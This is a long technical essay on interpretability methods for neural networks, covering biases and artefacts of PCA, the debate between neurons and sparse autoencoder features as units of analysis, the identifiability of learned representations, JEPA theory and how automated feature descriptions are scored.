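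Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar imbalance in features learned through training. They trained a small four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to output both an easy property, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. The network learned the easy property almost immediately and the hard one much later, but by the end it was perfectly accurate at both on unseen inputs.

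They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained. This calculation runs in the opposite direction from a probe, since it predicts the activations from the property. With the average activation subtracted, and $W$ for the best linear prediction from a property $f$, the share is

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f - h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

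Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, when a network computed both an easy property and a hard one, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in its activations and the hard one only about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and the hard property had no visible effect. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network computed a single, simple property.

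The network did use the hard property. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer for either property by shifting the activations along that property's direction, and the other answer stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large. The hard property needed a smaller shift, as expected if it accounted for less of the variance.

They traced the imbalance to two causes. One is that a network tends to give more variance to whatever it learns first. When they trained the network on the hard property before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close.

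The other cause is that a network can encode a non-linear property in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for "$X$ without $Y$" and "$Y$ without $X$" and combine the results. The intermediate steps differ, and no linear transformation turns one version into the other. Much of a network's variance may therefore come from the intermediate steps of a calculation and little from its result. To test this, the researchers gave a separate label to each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs and measured the variance the labels together explained. If the network had learned both properties at the same time, the easy one still explained much more. If it had learned the hard one first, the gap vanished and in some cases slightly reversed.

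Architecture and training can affect which property accounts for the most variance. In an image classifier without skip connections, it was colour, the easiest property to learn, while in ResNets it was shape, the hardest. In the small networks, combining one common optimiser with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, led the hard property to account for slightly more variance than the easy one.

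Properties present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. This is partly because a property present with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.25 for $p = 0.5$. Even if the network encoded both with the same strength, the rarer one would explain about a third as much variance.

These differences are arguably facts about the network rather than biases, since they affect how large a change is needed to alter its behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues accept much of this, but they are concerned about what researchers infer, because ranking directions by variance draws attention to some of a network's calculations and away from others. Ignoring variance would not help, since most directions in a large network may be noise. In their example, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect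 the output.

Large activations can be unimportant too. In the largest DINOv3 model, a few values in each patch's feature vector grew exceptionally large. *DINOv3* reports that removing them from the trained model hardly affected its performance, although penalising them during training did harm. These values were large in every patch of every image, so they could dominate a PCA unless the average is subtracted first, which removes much of their effect.

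### Waves and curves that PCA produces by itself

PCA can also produce regular patterns from data that contain none. Dyer and Kording discuss Shinn's 2023 finding that smooth signals, or signals that contain the same event at slightly different times, produce "phantom oscillations", which are principal components that look like oscillations.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* contains a short derivation for shifted signals, in an appendix on recordings from brain cells. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has its own strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

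$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t) + \tfrac{1}{2} a_i \tau_i^2\, z''(t)$$

All the variance would lie along one direction if there were no shifts. The shifts add a component that follows the slope $z'$, which has a peak and a trough, and a weaker one that follows $z''$, which has a trough between two peaks. A single bump thus produces a series of components with more and more peaks and troughs. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* reports that, in its recordings, the second and third components related to the animal's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and concludes that they were probably artefacts.

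Smooth signals produce waves for a different reason. Imagine measurements at $n$ moments arranged in a ring, and suppose that the covariance between two moments, $c$, depends only on how far apart they are. For any cosine wave that fits the ring a whole number of times,

$$\sum_{s} c(t-s)\cos(\omega s) = \cos(\omega t) \sum_{u} c(u)\cos(\omega u)$$

The right-hand side is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, whatever the data are about. In smooth data, slow waves have the most variance, so they are the first principal components. Konstantin (2012) showed a version of this in a blog post by running PCA on 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one vector. The leading components were almost perfect sine and cosine waves.

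Even a random walk, in which every step is independent of the last, looks orderly after PCA. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by a random amount at each step, $x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, they proved that

$$\text{share of variance}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}, \qquad \text{score}_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

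The first component carries 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve together about 95%. Plotting one component against another produces a Lissajous curve, the figure a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. For the first two components, the curve is a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

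Researchers had noted that most of the variance along the path a network's weights take during training lies in two principal components, but this is weak evidence that the path is simple. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the training of a ResNet-50, they found that the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

The same caution applies to activations with a natural order. Frames of a video change gradually, and neighbouring patches of an image look alike. If the layers' additions to a patch's residual stream were unrelated, the patch's path through the 24 layers of V-JEPA 2 would be a random walk, and a PCA plot of it would show a smooth arc. Arcs and circles therefore need particular care, because researchers also find circles in activations that do encode something circular, such as the days of the week.

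### A helix in a model of atomic nuclei

In *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues checked whether a helix they had found with PCA was this kind of artefact. They had trained networks to predict up to ten properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, the energy required to pull a nucleus apart. The network received the number of protons and the number of neutrons as separate symbols, each with its own learned list of activations, so the input did not indicate that 51 comes after 50. Yet the lists for successive numbers formed a helix when plotted on the first three principal components.

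They offered two arguments against the helix being a phantom oscillation. First, they kept only the leading components, set the others to zero, converted the result back to activations and ran the rest of the network. A relatively small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy, so the leading components contain most of what it needs. This is weaker evidence for the helix, because components that happen to look like waves would also preserve accuracy if they captured nearly all the variance.

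Their other argument is that the nuclear model's components differ in shape from phantom oscillations, which typically have one frequency per component, with slower waves carrying more variance. One of the model's components separated even from odd numbers of protons. Smoothness would not produce that, since it places neighbouring numbers close together. They compared the shapes by eye, however, not with a numerical test.

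I find their later experiments more convincing. Networks developed the helix when trained to predict binding energy, but not when trained on any other property alone. If PCA had produced the helix merely because the numbers form a sequence, it should have appeared in the networks trained on other properties too. Kitouni and colleagues also fitted a mathematical helix to the activations and changed its dimensions. Lengthening it shifted all the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it made the energy curves sharper. These effects resemble those of particular terms in a standard physics formula for binding energy.

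Some of the meaningful structure lay in components with less variance, which a plot of the first three would have left out. In the last hidden layer, the first component closely matched the formula's largest term, which grows with the total number of protons and neutrons. The fifth had a staircase pattern like the correction that physicists derive from the shell model, a more detailed theory of the nucleus. The seventh matched a term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd. The researchers selected these matches from a larger set of components, so some of the resemblance could be due to chance.

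### What PCA can establish

PCA reliably shows the directions along which a set of activations varies most, and how many of those directions are needed to reconstruct the activations to a chosen accuracy. It uses only the covariance matrix, so it gives the same components for any data sets with the same covariance. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points that have identical principal components: a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. Further tests are needed to determine what the directions mean.

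A shuffle test checks whether the activations vary together. The researcher shuffles each of the 1,024 numbers separately across inputs, repeats the PCA, and compares the shares of variance. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of a simulated network of neurons, used a permutation test of this kind with 10,000 repetitions. The $p$-value was the fraction of repetitions in which a component's share was larger in the shuffled data than in the real data. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so a random walk would easily pass the test. Ruling out phantom oscillations requires comparing the real activations with artificial data that are equally smooth but have no other structure.

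Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights tests whether training produced the pattern. In the experiment with easy and hard properties, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy one from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy before training. Coloured maps need the same comparison, because even a random network tends to give similar activations to similar-looking patches. Researchers have since applied random-weight baselines to sparse autoencoders.

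Researchers also need to test the components with little variance. They can remove these and measure which of the model's predictions get worse, or remove the leading components and train a probe on what remains. Lampinen and colleagues point out that intervening only on the leading components is not enough, because using PCA to choose the candidates leaves the other components untested. If researchers removed the first three components from V-JEPA 2's representations and a probe could still decode the ball's direction, the model would be encoding direction in components that its coloured map does not show.

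## Neurons and sparse features as units of analysis

Principal components are poor candidates for the separate parts of a representation because they must be orthogonal, cannot outnumber the activations, and can each mix several properties. Researchers who want to list the individual things a network encodes have mostly used either single neurons or entries in a learned dictionary of directions. Most moved from neurons to dictionary entries around 2023, and in 2026 some argued for moving back.

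In a transformer, a neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward step. Leaving out constants, the step computes

$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(h) = \sum_i n_i(h)\, w_i, \qquad n_i(h) = g(u_i \cdot h)$$

Neuron $i$ takes a weighted sum of the patch's activations $h$, applies a non-linear function $g$, multiplies a fixed vector $w_i$ by the result, and adds it to the residual stream. The Large version of V-JEPA 2 has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or about 98,000 in all.

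The mathematics gives some reason to treat neurons as real parts. Because $g$ acts on each neuron separately, rotating the 4,096 hidden values would change what the layer computes, even if the next weights undid the rotation. But rotating the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream would leave the model's output the same, apart from details of rescaling, if every layer's weights compensated for the rotation. So there is little reason to expect any single one of these numbers to mean something.

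### Cat faces and car fronts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how well single neurons in image classifiers match human concepts. The researchers used images labelled with over a thousand concepts, many of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each neuron $k$, they marked the image regions $M_k$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions $L_c$ labelled with concept $c$:

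$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

"Network Dissection" counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the image regions where it was most active and the regions labeled with that concept had an intersection over union above 0.04. That is a lenient standard, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. But the matches depended on the neurons' own axes. Rotating a layer's activations at random left far fewer axes that matched a concept, although a classifier could do equally well with either version.

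However, a neuron that best matches one concept can respond just as strongly to another. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded from them that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and looked for a better one.

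### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) sets out the usual assumptions, starting with the assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where there can be more features than dimensions. Most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero for any given input, and the directions are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product $x \cdot v_i$ approximates the strength of feature $i$.

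Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two numbers, and spreads their directions evenly like the spokes of a wheel:

$$v_A = (1,\, 0), \qquad v_B = (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad v_C = (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

Any two of these directions have an inner product of $-0.5$. If later layers read each feature with an inner product and set negative results to zero, they get the following:

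| Active features | Activations | Inner products with A, B, C | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. Two active together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement's usefulness therefore depends on how often the features coincide. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% of those inputs do. Larger networks can share dimensions among features with less interference, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03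 in size, compared with 0.5 for the three features here.

In the example, the first number changes with all three features and the second with B and C. A researcher who looked at either number alone would find it polysemantic.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes several ways this can happen. The simplest is two orthogonal features that do not line up with the neurons, such as $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions without interfering. Features encoded non-linearly can also produce polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is therefore only weak evidence for superposition.

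### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, the task is to recover the directions $v_i$ from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with a second, much simpler network. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of strengths $f$, and its decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

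ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction of length one, and together these columns form the dictionary. For V-JEPA 2's 1,024 activations per patch, a dictionary sixteen times as large would have 16,384 entries. The SAE's training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every strength above zero, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few entries. The researcher sets the balance between the two terms by choosing $\lambda$.

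The charge has a side effect. If a single entry with exactly the right direction has to reconstruct a feature of strength $a$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Every strength comes out too small. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) popularised a variant, the TopK SAE, that avoids this. It keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and drops the second term of the loss:

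$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e (h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

With $k = 32$, an SAE describes each patch using 32 of its 16,384 dictionary entries. Researchers add a small term to the training loss to revive entries that have stopped activating.

Researchers usually take a dictionary entry to stand for one feature of the network. The column of $W_d$ is the direction that encodes the feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present in a given input. However, the loss doesn't measure meaning or how the network uses the activation. It only favours short descriptions, which can differ from the network's own parts. Suppose a network encodes "red" and "ball" along two orthogonal directions, and most balls in the data are red. For a red ball with both features at strength 1, two separate entries incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "red ball"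 entry, halfway between them, reconstructs the same activation with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours merging the two features, even if the network treats them separately.

SAEs seemed to partly fix the problem with neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the early layers of the network in which researchers had first described the problem. Earlier work had found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, but some orientations were missing. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps, and they split some polysemantic neurons into features that responded to fewer kinds of thing.

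### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had abandoned neurons because of a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original evidence. It included a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

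The cat-and-car neuron also has a new explanation. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. If so, a V shape with no cat or car around it should also activate the neuron, which the superposition explanation doesn't predict.

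Cammarata's experiments on InceptionV1 are harder to dismiss than a reinterpretation of old examples. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the original neurons were hard to interpret because the network had too few for its concepts, retraining it with the same number of neurons should not have helped much.

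Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small networks were coarser, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network had a neuron for each kind. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

The evidence for language models is rougher. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a non-linear "gate", so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

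Some of that change is certainly in the standard of judgement rather than in the models. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it detects one thing or three depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% as a rough guide. The essay calls the pattern recursive generalization, meaning that a neuron develops offshoots from what it already detects. One neuron began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. This history is plausible, and watching a neuron during training can confirm it. But enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two things, so an offshoot counts as related only if the steps are visible in training.

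### What a neuron adds, and how many a model needs

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, asked what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked what makes it active. They checked their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. To read a neuron's output vector they used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an average of Jacobians over many positions in text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later layer changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly, so the average gives a rough estimate of which words a vector in the middle of the network makes more likely.

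One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron is clearly polysemantic by the older standard, despite having the same effect in both cases. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

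In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron adds the same vector each time, with only its sign and length changing, so one that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would not be counted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the J-lens readout, and that a version which mostly discards them more reliably brings out the concepts used in a model's reasoning.

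*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Interpreting neurons this way therefore has some practical use, whether or not the neurons count as monosemantic.

A second argument for neurons is that a model needs few of them at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of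 many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero for every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones depend on it. They grouped the neuron's strong activations into modes, each with its own role. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they make their claim only about strong activations, roughly those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

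inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model has to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

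The same post questions the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, and that expert is active for every token. When its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, and expects that the result may be different there.

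This is consistent with the claim that each neuron is readable, but it limits how useful readable neurons are, because a person cannot follow an explanation with 286,000 parts for a single token.

Other replies concern the texts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody anticipated, and would like to see the tests repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes mixed reactions from established researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks the field can explain under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work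 interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

The two sides may be partly talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward steps. The residual stream needs compression much more because it has to carry the results of every layer in relatively few numbers. If the neurons were compressed as well, the interference would cause too much noise. Linsefors also cites evidence from a method for splitting a network's weights into components, which found fewer active components than there were neurons.

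If that is right, neurons could be a good unit for describing what a layer computes, and SAEs could still be needed to describe what a patch's activations contain at a given depth. Probes and coloured maps of video models use those activations, so the case for neurons doesn't apply to them. The evidence for neurons also comes from other kinds of model, namely InceptionV1, which learned from labelled photographs, and language models.

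### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the units

Neurons are at least well defined, in that two researchers with the same weights will find the same neurons in a layer. But if they retrain the network from a different random start, most of those neurons may have no counterpart in the new network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models with different random initialisations and found that only 1 to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across them.

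With learned directions the problem begins earlier, before any second network is involved. Suppose that two independent quantities produce a set of videos: the speed of a ball, $z_1$, and its size, $z_2$, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Some function $g$, which nobody knows, turns them into a video $x = g(z)$. Now rotate the two quantities by 45 degrees:

$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

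A standard Gaussian has the density $p(z) \propto e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2/2}$, which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation $R$ doesn't change distances, so $z' = Rz$ has exactly the same distribution, and its two parts are also independent. The videos stay the same too if a different function produces them:

$$x = g(z) = g(R^{-1} z') = g'(z')$$

An account of the data that uses speed and size therefore predicts exactly the same videos as one that uses two mixtures of speed and size, so no number of additional videos can help to choose between them. People prefer speed and size because they already have words for them.

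Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of independent latent variables, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing the distribution of the data. They then trained more than 12,000 models with methods meant to separate such variables. They found that the random seed and training settings often mattered more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels.

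One way around the proof is to assume more about the variables, for example that they are sparse. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along a few spokes, as in the example with A, B and C, and a rotation would visibly move those spokes. Under that assumption, an SAE can in principle find the right directions, but we need experiments to tell whether it does so for a real network.

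### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They then matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one by the similarity of their directions. For SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries had a match in the other dictionary. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than those trained with the older L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

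Overlap between SAEs might also be low because the network has far more features than the dictionary has entries, so each SAE finds a different selection of real features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) helps to test this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. Leask and colleagues inserted entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked the reconstruction. Some entries improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others were finer or slightly different versions of existing entries and could only replace them.

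This fits the milder reading, in which a big enough dictionary would solve the problem. But Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary and found that many entries were themselves sums of simpler parts. An entry for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary may therefore add combinations, like the merged "red ball", instead of smaller pieces, and there may be no size at which the entries are both complete and indivisible.

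Fel and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *Archetypal SAE*. They require every dictionary direction $d_i$ to be a weighted average of real activations $c_j$, or of the centres of clusters of them:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

An ordinary SAE can put its directions anywhere in activation space. A constrained variant keeps them among the activations that the network actually produces, and a relaxed version lets them lie a short distance away to improve reconstruction. On several vision models, including DINOv2, the resulting dictionaries were much more similar across training runs than those of ordinary SAEs.

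Stability matters because a result that changes with the random seed is unlikely to be a fact about the network. But stability is also easy to achieve. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time, and that doesn't make them the network's own parts. The archetypal constraint may simply lead every run to the same one of many equally good dictionaries.

### What a JEPA objective determines

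An SAE is trained after the model it analyzes, which leaves open whether the model's own training helps determine the units of analysis. Two theoretical results from 2026 answer different parts of this question for JEPAs.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, ask which features the encoder keeps when it has room for only some of them. They consider a JEPA that predicts the encoding of the next observation, with a regulariser that fixes the total amount of information in the encoding. Write $Y_t(S)$ for the values at time $t$ of a set of features $S$. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps a set that, among those that fit, has the largest

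$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

This is the information that the set's present values provide about its own next values, and it can't be calculated one feature at a time. For example, suppose an encoder has room for two bits. A traffic light turns red or green at random at each step, a cyclist rides or stops according to the light a step earlier, and an unrelated lamp flickers at random. None of the three provides any information about its own next value, and the cyclist and lamp together provide none about theirs. But the light and the cyclist together provide one bit, because the light determines what the cyclist does next. So the encoder should keep the light, even though the light itself is unpredictable.

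Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs on simple image sequences to test this. An unpredictable feature did become easier for a probe to read as it became more useful for predicting the other features. The theory also explains some unwelcome findings by other researchers. One JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. In another experiment, a small fixed pattern added to the images took up most of the encoding, because a pattern that never changes is the easiest thing to predict.

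V-JEPA 2 differs from this idealised model because it fills in hidden patches and relies on a moving average instead of a regulariser. The theory still gives a reason not to assume that a video model encodes a ball's motion just because motion is informative.

It does not determine how the encoder arranges the information it keeps. Levy and colleagues count a feature as represented if one can recover its value from the encoding by any means, and mutual information stays the same under every invertible transformation, including rotations. The encoder could therefore store the light and the cyclist along separate directions or mix them thoroughly.

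Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, take up that half. They cite a proof by Klindt and colleagues (2026) that, in a particular Gaussian model, a JEPA recovers the variables behind the data up to an orthogonal transformation, which is to say up to the rotation that caused the trouble above. To remove it, they give the predictor information about actions. Suppose that $d$ variables $s_1, \dots, s_d$ determine each observation, that one can in principle work them out from it, and that the available actions change the variables' dynamics in enough different ways. The condition calls for $2d + 1$ suitably varied actions, or seven for three variables. Then a perfectly trained encoder with $d$ outputs recovers

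$$z = \big(r_1(s_{\pi(1)}),\, \dots,\, r_d(s_{\pi(d)})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is some reordering and each $r_i$ is an invertible function of one variable. Every output then corresponds to exactly one variable, though possibly on a stretched scale. This holds because actions differ in how they affect each variable. If braking changes a car's speed and steering changes its heading, an output that mixes speed with heading will respond to both actions, and the transition model cannot treat the outputs separately.

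The theorem assumes that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as there are variables, that the objective preserves information, and that training reaches the best possible solution. In the accompanying experiments, recovery survived moderate violations of these assumptions in synthetic environments. V-JEPA 2's encoder departs from them further. It learned from internet video with no record of actions, and its 1,024 numbers per patch don't match any known number of variables, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the ball's direction to have its own axis.

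## Descriptions in words and how they are scored

If neither the data nor the training objective determines which units a network uses, researchers can still ask whether a given unit makes sense to them. They usually test this by checking whether a description such as "something moving left" correctly predicts when the unit will be active on new inputs.

*Network Dissection* could only match neurons to a fixed list of concepts. Free-text descriptions don't have this limit, but someone has to write and test them. Language models now do most of this work, since one SAE can have tens of thousands of features.

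### Automatic interpretation

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the usual procedure, which has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record where the dictionary entry is active.
2. Show a language model the passages where the entry is most active, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
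3. Give a language model the description and a set of test passages, and have it predict where the entry is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The prediction task comes in three versions. In detection, the language model decides which passages contain a token that activates the entry. In fuzzing, special characters mark some tokens in each passage, and the language model decides in which passages the marked tokens activate the entry. A description of the general topic may be enough for detection, but for fuzzing the description also needs to identify the particular words. In simulation, the oldest version, the language model predicts how active the entry is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. Simulation takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use the other two.

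*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical set-up. For each entry, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from up to 15 of the passages that activated the entry most strongly. A second copy of the model then classified 100 passages, of which 50 activated the entry at various strengths and 50 were random passages that did not. The score was the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

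A vague description can score very well on this test. Suppose an entry is active only for tennis, and its description is "sport". If 5% of random passages are about sport, the description will correctly classify all 50 tennis passages and misclassify only two or three of the others, for a score of about 0.97. Passages about football would expose the mistake, but a random sample contains few of them. A low score is also ambiguous, because the language model may have missed a pattern that a person would notice.

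The test also covers only what activates an entry, not the entry's effect on the output. The neuron that raises the probability of "John" has a simple effect, but a description of the passages that activate it would have to include both password cracking and the Gospels.

### A score for images

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoided descriptions altogether. Their monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a neuron are to one another. They first rescale the neuron's activations so that $a_n$, its activation for image $n$, lies between 0 and 1. A separate network, DINOv2, then turns each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists gives the similarity $s_{nm}$ of the two images. The score for a neuron is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with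 more weight on pairs that both activate it strongly:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under that formula, an entry that is active for few images could not score close to 1, but many in the paper do, so the reported scores presumably come from the version above.

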